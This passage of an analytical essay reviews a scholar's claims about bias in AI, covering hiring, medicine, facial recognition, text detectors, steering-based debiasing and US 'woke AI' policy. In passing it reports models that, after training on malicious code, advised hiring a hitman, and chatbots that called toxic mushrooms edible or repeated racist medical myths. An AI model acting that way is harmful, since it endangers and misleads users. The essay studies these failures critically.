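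A larger study found a preference in the same direction in smaller models. Kamruzzaman and Kim (2025), in *The Impact of Disability Disclosure on Fairness and Bias*, asked five models to choose among three candidates who differed only in their answer to a disability question. All five most often picked the candidate who reported no disability. The models had to choose somebody, so even a slight preference could decide every case. The study is therefore better evidence of the preference's direction than of its size. American employers are also supposed to keep such answers from the people who make hiring decisions.

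In *ABLEIST*, Phutane, Jung and colleagues (2025) tested newer models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They had six models write 2,820 conversations between hiring managers, and 99.7 percent of those about disabled candidates contained at least one of eight kinds of harm. The criteria are broad, though, and cover both open doubts about a blind teacher's competence and the remark that "with the right tools" disabled people can be just as productive as anyone else. The study measured how the models wrote about candidates, not whom they would hire.

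The difference may exist because developers worked harder on race and gender than on disability, but none of these studies tests that explanation. According to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026), a federal judge ruled in June that Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, must face a claim that its tools reject people over signs of disability such as gaps in employment. The plaintiffs also allege discrimination by race, sex and age. Workday calls the claims false and says its technology looks only at qualifications, and the court has not yet decided who is right.

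### The imagined hospital

Williams imagines a hospital in which an x-ray AI, a kidney-disease AI and a chatbot jointly advise doctors. The scenario as a whole is hypothetical, but some evidence supports each part of it.

The first link is real. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Gichoya and colleagues showed that image models could predict patients' self-reported race from chest x-rays and other scans with high accuracy. Doctors cannot do this by eye, and the researchers could not fully explain how the models did it. An image model could therefore treat patients differently by race even if nobody gave it their race.

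The best-documented problem for the second link is a formula that doesn't involve AI. Doctors estimate kidney function from a blood test, and a widely used 2009 formula multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. A Black patient who would otherwise have scored 18 therefore scored 20.9, which was too high to start building up time on the American transplant waiting list, where the cutoff is 20. As two doctors explain in Science Friday's *How AI Chatbots Can Reinforce Racial Bias In Medicine* (2023), kidney specialists rejected the use of race in 2021, two years before the essay appeared.

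Williams's alternative, an AI that recommends lower standards of care, has better support. In 2019, Obermeyer and colleagues examined an algorithm that American hospitals used to select patients for extra help. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost and used the result as a measure of need. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white ones, so the algorithm ranked the Black patients as less needy. In *Bombshell Stanford study finds ChatGPT and Google’s Bard answer medical questions*, Burke and O'Brien (2023) report that the same algorithm was used for 70 million patients. The case fits Williams's account of how values enter through design, since the mistake was in what the algorithm's builders chose to predict.

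Three months after the essay appeared, researchers led from Stanford asked ChatGPT, GPT-4, Bard and Anthropic's Claude questions about race and medicine, repeating each question five times. All four gave some false answers about kidney function, lung capacity or skin thickness. Some answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4 justified the old kidney formula with the claim that Black people have different muscle mass. Other answers correctly advised against using race, and most answers about the supposed genetic basis of race were also right, which the dermatologist Roxana Daneshjou, one of the researchers, attributed to additional training.

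Adam Rodman, a doctor who had tested GPT-4, objected that "no one in their right mind" in medicine would ask a chatbot to calculate kidney function. Daneshjou replied that a medical student might well look up the formula that way. The study shows that chatbots repeated racist claims, but it didn't measure harm to patients, and companies have since replaced all four models.

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study that came closer to clinical decisions, Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases and changed only the description of the patient. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy, and mental health assessments far more often for some groups, including gay and transgender patients. The problem therefore persisted after the 2023 chatbots, although it no longer looks like models repeating a myth.

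The links don't connect as neatly as Williams suggests. If the second AI already misdiagnoses Black patients, it will do so whether or not the first one identifies their race. Inferring race from an x-ray would matter only if a later step used the result, for instance to choose the old kidney formula. The last link, in which doctors accept the advice, is plausible because people followed a biased AI in the University of Washington experiment, but that experiment was about hiring.

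### Faces and policing

Williams writes that "predictive policing systems tied to algorithmic facial recognition" misidentify Black people and recommend over-policing in Black neighborhoods. These are two different technologies, and neither requires a language model. Facial recognition compares a photograph with other photographs, while predictive policing uses records of past crime to forecast where offenses will happen or who will be involved.

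Good evidence supports the claim about misidentification. In 2019, the American standards agency NIST tested 189 facial recognition programs. When the programs compared two photographs, false matches were often 10 to 100 times as common for Black and Asian faces as for white ones, depending on the program. Some of the most accurate programs had much smaller gaps.

More recent figures come from Britain's National Physical Laboratory, which tested the program that searches the national police database. The laboratory searched for people who were not in the database. At a low matching threshold, the program produced false matches for 0.04 percent of white subjects, 4.0 percent of Asian subjects and 5.5 percent of Black subjects. Black women had the highest rate, at 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men. A higher threshold reduces false matches but also misses more people who are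 in the database.

"Regularly" is too strong a description of every such system, but the errors have had serious consequences. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, who is Black, in 2020 after a false match, and most known wrongful arrests of this kind in the United States involve Black people.

Separate evidence on predictive policing comes from a simulation published in 2016, in which Lum and Isaac fed drug-crime records from Oakland, California, into a forecasting algorithm. The algorithm would have directed police toward Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates. It had learned where police made arrests, which is a poor guide to where people use drugs. Predictive policing and facial recognition could reinforce each other, since heavier policing puts more Black people's photographs into police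 databases, where a face search can wrongly match them. Williams doesn't spell out this connection.

His shorter examples about cameras are also based on real incidents. Around 2010, a Nikon camera showed an Asian American family a message asking whether someone had blinked, and in 2015 Google's photo service labeled two Black people as gorillas. Both incidents suggest inadequate testing, but they are old and are not evidence about chatbots.

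### Disability benefits

At the start of the preprint, Williams says he "learned" from AI that people who need disability assistance get more of it in a facility than at home. He does not show a chatbot answer that makes this claim. The claim is probably based on American law. Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes, requires states to cover nursing homes for people who qualify but leaves most home care optional. States can therefore limit home care and keep waiting lists, a policy that disability advocates call institutional bias. A chatbot that described this arrangement would be reporting a fact, and the injustice would be in the policy.

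Williams's later claim that benefits algorithms depend on "outdated notions about standards of care" has a clearer basis. In 2016, Arkansas stopped relying on nurses' judgment to set hours of home care and began using a formula that sorted people into groups by their answers to an assessment. The Verge reported in 2018 that Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours of help a week to 32. A lawsuit revealed errors in the software, including one that affected people with cerebral palsy, and a judge ordered the state to stop using it.

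The Arkansas formula supports Williams's point that designers build values into technology. It doesn't support his account of how machines pick up prejudice from text, because people wrote the formula's rules. It also doesn't show an algorithm favoring facilities, since it only divided up care at home.

### Detectors of AI-written text

In the preprint, Williams names sources for only one example, the claim that AI-writing detectors misjudge text by neurodivergent people. He says that Rua Williams of Purdue University and the AI researcher Janelle Shane "have shown" this, and that the plagiarism-checking company Turnitin admitted to false positives in May 2023. He cites no study or error rate for neurodivergent writers. Turnitin did concede that its detector made more mistakes than it had first estimated, but its figures were for writers in general.

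The best-known early evidence comes from a 2023 study in which Liang and colleagues ran seven AI-text detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly labeled 61.3 percent of these essays as AI-written, while they made few mistakes on essays by American eighth graders. Many detectors of the time looked for predictable wording, which is common in AI text and in writing by people with smaller vocabularies. The sample was small, but the gap was too large to be explained by chance.

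That result does not hold for every later detector. Pangram is a detector trained on many labeled examples of human and AI text. In 2026, critics called it racist after it flagged several prize-winning stories by writers of color as entirely AI-written. The organizations behind the Commonwealth and Caine prizes said their investigations supported the writers, but they did not publish their evidence.

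A statistics blogger, Jessica, in *The 2026 Pangram social justice misinformation wars*, defends the program and collects the audits. Pangram's own test of its October 2026 version found no false positives in 15,420 documents by students writing in English as a second language. If those documents are typical, the true rate is probably below about 1 in 5,000. Other researchers' tests point the same way:

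- Epoch AI, a research group, found no false positives in 495 human-written passages.
- The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara ran 25 earlier Caine Prize stories through the program, and it judged all of them human-written.
- Tuhin Chakrabarty checked 187 books by African authors and found one in which Pangram marked at least 1 percent of the text as AI-written.

The linguist Emily Bender replied that perfect results usually point to a flawed evaluation. Jessica answered that a company can deliberately set its detector to avoid false accusations and accept missing more AI text. Epoch AI's results fit this explanation, since Pangram missed about 10 percent of AI passages that imitated a particular author. The audits make a general bias against non-native or African writers unlikely, but they cannot show who wrote the disputed stories.

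None of the audits Jessica lists looks separately at neurodivergent writers, the group in Williams's example. Researchers could test his claim on text that these writers produced before ChatGPT existed, which a chatbot is unlikely to have written.

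## Whether bias can be corrected, and whose values should guide the correction

Williams accepts that no chatbot will ever be free of bias, but he proposes five remedies: bias bracketing, training data that is in the public domain or given with consent, "bullshit engine" labels, design led by marginalized people, and oversight that goes further than a pause in development.

### Bias bracketing

Williams concedes that a system able to question its own associations would be hard to build, since most people are bad at examining their own biases. He sets this as a goal without giving a method, but several existing techniques partly achieve it.

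The simplest way to correct bias is to tell the model to avoid it. In February 2023, five months before the essay, Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *The Capacity for Moral Self-Correction in Large Language Models* that large models gave fewer stereotyped answers when given this instruction. But in a test on law class admissions, such instructions turned the largest model's bias against Black students into a bias in their favor. Instructions also failed to prevent discrimination in Karvonen and Marks's hiring tests.

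Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes text. They found the patterns that tracked race and gender and neutralized them, which brought the gaps in interview rates below 2.5 percentage points. Engineers call this method steering.

In *DSO*, a team from Apple and Carnegie Mellon University (Monteiro Paes, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2026) tried steering on the kind of pronoun puzzle that Williams gave Bard. They replaced each chosen activation *h* with *h* + λ(*ah* + *b*), where *a* and *b* are learned and λ sets the strength, from 0 (no change) to 1.

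To learn *a* and *b*, the researchers used 600 ambiguous examples. If the model mostly gave the stereotyped answer for an occupation, they subtracted a point for each stereotyped answer and added one for any other answer. If it mostly didn't, they reversed the scoring. They also discouraged changes to many activations at once and limited how much the model's output could change.

Their bias score is the difference between the share of stereotyped answers and the share of counter-stereotyped answers, averaged over occupations. They also used sentences in which the pronoun has only one sensible reading, and recorded how often the model said it did not know.

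| Model | Bias score, before and after | "Don't know" on clear sentences | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 60.4% → 5.9% | 13.6% → 45.6% | 64.5% → 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.5% → 6.6% | 10.9% → 17.9% | 72.7% → 71.6% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% → 26.9% | 26.2% → 26.5% | 51.2% → 49.6% |

Steering worked much better than asking the models to avoid bias, which lowered the score by only 6 to 10 points, but steering also made the models give fewer correct answers about clear sentences. The smaller Qwen model's share of correct answers fell from about 76 to 54 percent because it answered less often, though it was almost always right when it did. The larger one lost only about 5 points.

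In the team's tests on models that read images, steering changed less than 0.005 percent of the weights. So Williams's pumpkin pie comparison is half right. Engineers don't have to rework the whole model, but a small change can still make it worse in other ways.

The experiment covers only occupations and two genders. A model can also get a perfect bias score by picking each person equally often, without detecting that the sentence is ambiguous. The researchers chose which association to correct. Steering can set aside a prejudice that somebody has already identified, but Williams wants a system that also finds the ones people have missed.

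### Whether prejudice comes with the design

In *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, a position paper in *Computational Linguistics*, Resnik (2025) argues that no such correction can solve the problem. Resnik compares three facts about American nurses. They work in healthcare, which is part of what the word "nurse" means. They are likely to wear blue at work, which could easily have been otherwise but is harmless to use. They are also likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion, but this would be a bad reason to assume that a woman at a party is a nurse.

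A model encounters all three facts as patterns of words that occur together. Next-token training rewards it for learning each of them and doesn't mark the third as one it shouldn't act on.

Preference training adds human judgment, but Resnik considers it a weak remedy. It replaces the biases of a vast number of writers with those of a much smaller group of raters instructed by the developer. Developers also have to keep the model close to its original state, or it can learn to produce gibberish that scores well. Monteiro Paes and colleagues' limit on drift is a similar compromise.

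Resnik compares mitigating bias to squeezing a balloon, where pressure in one place causes a bulge in another. He cites an experiment by Betley and colleagues, who trained models to write malicious code and found that the models also gave harmful advice on unrelated subjects. One model advised a user who was fed up with her husband to hire a hitman.

Resnik's argument explains why prejudice keeps coming back, but "inevitable" is too strong. He acknowledges having no proof that models fail to learn the distinction between the three facts. He also assumes that developers train models on a huge, mostly unselected body of text and on nothing else that would connect words to the world, and he accepts that his conclusion could change if training methods do. Many newer models also learn from images, though images carry stereotypes too.

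Resnik suggests that designers separate a word's stable meaning from the circumstances in which people use it. The meaning of "nurse," for example, does not include gender. He offers this as a direction for research, not a tested design. His proposal is closer to bias bracketing than steering is, because the system itself would represent which associations are incidental.

### Consent, labels, design and oversight

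Developers can build a language model without taking text indiscriminately. In 2025, a group led by the nonprofit EleutherAI released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of public domain and openly licensed text. The group trained two models on this text that performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of similar size, using similar amounts of computing power. But many authors chose an open license before they had heard of chatbots, so the license is not quite the consent Williams asks for.

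Requiring consent also does little about prejudice. Much public domain text consists of old books with old attitudes, and Williams's 2026 chapter describes the Enron emails as public domain. His rule would therefore allow the Enron emails, the collection he blames most. The record of where data came from would help more with bias, because researchers need the training text to tell whether a model amplifies the prejudice in it or only repeats it.

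Lawmakers have partly addressed labeling. The European Union's AI Act and a California law on companion chatbots include duties to tell users that they are talking to a machine. OpenAI voluntarily goes a little further, with a line under ChatGPT's text box warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. None of these labels states that the product is not a truth-telling machine.

Williams expects companies to resist such duties by calling them impossible. His example is watermarking, which hides a statistical mark in AI-written text. He notes that companies called it infeasible even though OpenAI had a version it rated 99.9 percent accurate. A watermark would show where a text came from, but not whether it is true or fair.

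Putting marginalized people in charge of design would mean giving them control of budgets, data and release decisions. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, comes close. It collected more than 300 hours of speech from volunteers in ten days, built speech recognition for the Māori language and kept control of the data. But building speech recognition for one language is a much smaller task than building a general chatbot.

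Anthropic tried a weaker version in 2023, when it and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. A model trained on those rules showed less bias than a comparison model on nine social dimensions and did no worse at language or math. But the participants were a cross-section of the public, and Anthropic still made the design decisions.

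The "pause" in the essay refers to calls such as a March 2023 open letter asking laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for six months, which they did not do. American oversight has since developed mainly through cooperation. In June 2026, President Trump created a voluntary process for reviewing the national security risks of advanced AI before release, as the Fox journalist Chris Williams (2026) reports in *Trump's new AI executive order*. In September, the White House announced another order and an accord with the industry. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

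Reducing prejudice in AI has also become a lower priority in American policy. Smith notes that in 2025 the standards agency NIST dropped "AI fairness" from the skills it expected of scientists working with its AI safety institute, and told them to reduce "ideological bias" instead. The European law is closer to what Williams wants, since it classes hiring as a high-risk use and requires training data to be examined for bias.

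### Whether "bullshit engine" still fits

In the preprint, Williams defines bullshit engines as systems "designed only" to produce words that are likely to fit the user's input. "Only" is no longer accurate, because current systems can also look up sources and run calculations. Some write mathematical proofs for a checker such as Lean, a program that rejects a proof if any step does not follow. Developers can reward a model for proofs that pass, so part of its training depends on whether its answers are correct.

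Williams doesn't discuss proof checkers in his 2026 chapter, so his answer here is an inference. He writes there that these systems cannot care about facts "so far as they are currently constructed", and that companies can reduce bullshitting but never end it. He would probably reply that the checker establishes whether a proof is correct. The model produces failed proofs by the same process as good ones, and a person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended claim.

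Williams gives an example about search from his own experience. Soon after Google added image search to Bard, he asked Bard for ten wild mushrooms to forage, with recipes. Bard got some right but described some toxic species as edible and included tasting notes for them.

This reply works for a model on its own, but not for a system that returns a proof only after it has passed the check. Human mathematicians also fail many times before they publish a theorem, and nobody calls the theorem bullshit for that reason. The label "bullshit" now fits an unchecked answer better than a whole class of products. But a checker is little help against prejudice, because no program can certify that a reference letter describes a woman fairly.

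### Whether correcting bias adds bias

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos rejects the idea of correcting algorithms for bias. In his 2020 Spectator article *We must stop militant liberals from politicizing artificial intelligence*, he argues that a learning algorithm is a mathematical formula that contains no notion of race or gender, and can no more be racist than *y* = *ax* + *b*. He accepts that data can be biased, but argues that "debiasing" means inserting a preference for certain groups, which makes the algorithm worse at its job.

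His argument is strongest in his credit card example. Suppose that 60 percent of male applicants and 50 percent of female applicants would repay, and that an algorithm identifies exactly who they are. A lender that must approve equal shares of men and women then has to reject men who would repay or accept women who would not. Some results from language models also support Domingos, including the reversed bias in Anthropic's law class test and newer models' preference for Black and female job applicants.

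The statistician Andrew Gelman thinks Domingos is half right. In *Retired computer science professor argues that decisions are being made by algorithms*, he agrees that debiasing can make things worse, because people rarely know the size of a bias, which can change with the setting. But he argues that if *x* is biased, then *ax* + *b* is biased too, and that a formula can make the bias look respectable.

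Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024), in *The Technology of Outrage*, add that Domingos has described the human brain as running a learning algorithm. If people are algorithms and algorithms cannot be biased, then people cannot be biased, which is absurd. They make the argument work by limiting it to algorithms that have not yet been given any data, but nobody uses those to make decisions.

Correcting bias can also improve an algorithm. When Obermeyer and colleagues worked with the maker of the hospital algorithm to predict patients' health as well as their costs, its racial bias fell by 84 percent. The new version was also better at finding the sickest patients, which was the program's purpose. Domingos's objection applies to quotas imposed on accurate predictions, but not to repairing a bad measurement.

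### Neutrality as a condition of sale

The American government has taken up a different objection, that AI companies build left-wing views into their models. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed the order "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which sets conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), the budget office's memo on carrying out the order, lists two principles. Under "truth-seeking", models must give accurate answers and indicate uncertainty. Under "ideological neutrality", developers "shall not intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

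The case for such a rule is stronger than the word "woke" suggests. Millions of people may take political information from a few models, and they can't argue with a slant they don't notice. In *Algorithmic Political Bias in Artificial Intelligence Systems*, Peters (2022) pointed out that research on algorithmic discrimination concentrates on race and gender and largely neglects political orientation.

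Some evidence suggests that chatbots lean left. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *川普政府打擊「覺醒AI」偏見 科技業質疑監管可行性* (2026), summarizes a Washington Post analysis of chatbot answers on about 29 sensitive issues. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments on almost all of them. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 gave left-leaning answers 43 percent of the time and both sides 47 percent of the time, but never the right-leaning side alone. These results don't show whether anyone intended the slant. In 2025, scholars told NPR there was no proof that any major chatbot had been designed to give liberal answers, according to WBHM's *Trump’s new AI policies keep culture war focus on tech companies*.

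The rules are now taking effect. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing policies, and vendors that refuse to correct violations can lose their contracts. The General Services Administration, which handles much federal purchasing, issued its AI contract clause around the start of October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’*, describes relief among people who had commented on the draft and worries about how the clause will work in practice. The memo exempts national security systems but encourages agencies to apply it to them where practicable. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that the Pentagon then issued its own guidance. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

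The Business Software Alliance, whose members include Microsoft and OpenAI, called the draft clause unworkable. It argued that language models give probabilistic answers and cannot be perfectly accurate, and asked for a duty of "commercially reasonable" effort instead.

The word "intentionally" matters most for Williams's argument. A model that absorbs a stereotype from its training text doesn't break the neutrality rule, because nobody put the stereotype there on purpose, though a false statement could still violate the truth-seeking principle. But a developer who deliberately corrects the stereotype might be accused of encoding an ideology. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that David Sacks, then the president's AI adviser, described diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) as the order's main target.

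Yet the memo also requires agencies to ask vendors for documents about their models, and allows them to ask for hidden instructions and the results of bias tests. Williams wants the same honesty from companies, for different reasons.

### Williams's reply

Williams answers both objections by saying that nobody can remove values from technology. In the 2026 chapter, he retells Langdon Winner's story of Robert Moses, whose bridges over New York parkways were too low for buses and so kept out people without cars, many of them Black or Puerto Rican. Williams mentions critics who doubt that Moses intended this or point to other bus routes. But Winner's argument also covers unintended values, so a rule against intentional bias would miss much of the problem.

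Williams's broad sense of "bias" has support in recent philosophy. Johnson describes a theory on which "bias exists anywhere induction does". For instance, the eye receives a flat image that fits many possible scenes, and the visual system settles on one partly by assuming that light comes from above. Without any such assumptions, a mind or machine could not draw conclusions from limited evidence.

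If every useful system is biased in this sense, however, calling a system biased no longer criticizes it. *AI biases as asymmetries* (2025) therefore proposes three grounds for calling a bias unacceptable: it makes the system less accurate, it distributes something unfairly, or it breaks a valid rule of reasoning. Even when one of these grounds applies, people have to weigh the case, because accepting some unfairness or inaccuracy may be the best available option.

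Technology cannot be free of values, but that does not rule out a more modest kind of neutrality. A soccer referee enforces rules that are full of values and can still treat both teams alike. Stanford HAI's *Toward Political Neutrality in AI* takes a similar view and lists eight techniques for approximating political neutrality. Someone can therefore accept Williams's argument that no model is without values and still demand that a model treat Democrats and Republicans alike.

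Williams goes further in the 2026 chapter, where he responds to AI researchers' common worry that systems will not be "aligned" with human values. He argues that AI is already aligned, with values that are "very, very human", poorly examined and often terrible, including racism, sexism, efficiency and control. The remark is a useful correction to talk of "human values" as if they were all good. But researchers usually call a system aligned when it does what its developers or users intend, and a model that keeps a stereotype its developers tried to remove does not. The claim also fits poorly with models that now favor women in hiring.

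Williams would let the people most exposed to harm lead in deciding whose values should count, but he does not explain what to do when they disagree with one another.

### Google's racially diverse Nazis

In February 2024, Google's Gemini produced pictures of Black and Asian people in Nazi-era German uniforms, along with Black and Asian founding fathers and ethnically diverse Vikings. Google apologized and stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people for several months.

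Trump's order, published on govinfo, argues against DEI by citing an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, including the founding fathers and the Vikings. According to the order, the model did this because its developer had put diversity ahead of accuracy.

Williams reads the episode differently. He says somebody who wanted to prove a point about "wokeness" asked Gemini for "racially diverse Nazis", and it supplied them because such systems try to give users what they ask for. He sees the case as an example of a bullshit engine at work.

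His version doesn't fit the best-known pictures. The New York Times published images that a user got by asking for a "1943 German Solidier", a misspelled prompt that didn't mention race. Google's explanation also contradicts his, since the company said that Gemini had overcorrected for diversity (Michigan Public, 2025).

The order is right that a deliberate correction caused the error, but this doesn't show that Google should have left the model uncorrected. Image generators had often shown too few women and people of color in ordinary jobs. A varied set of doctors is a reasonable answer to a request for "a doctor", which leaves the person's race and sex open, whereas a request for America's founding fathers does not. Google applied the same correction to both kinds of request, and so missed the distinction Resnik draws with his example of nurses, between what a word or a historical fact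 determines and what is only usual.
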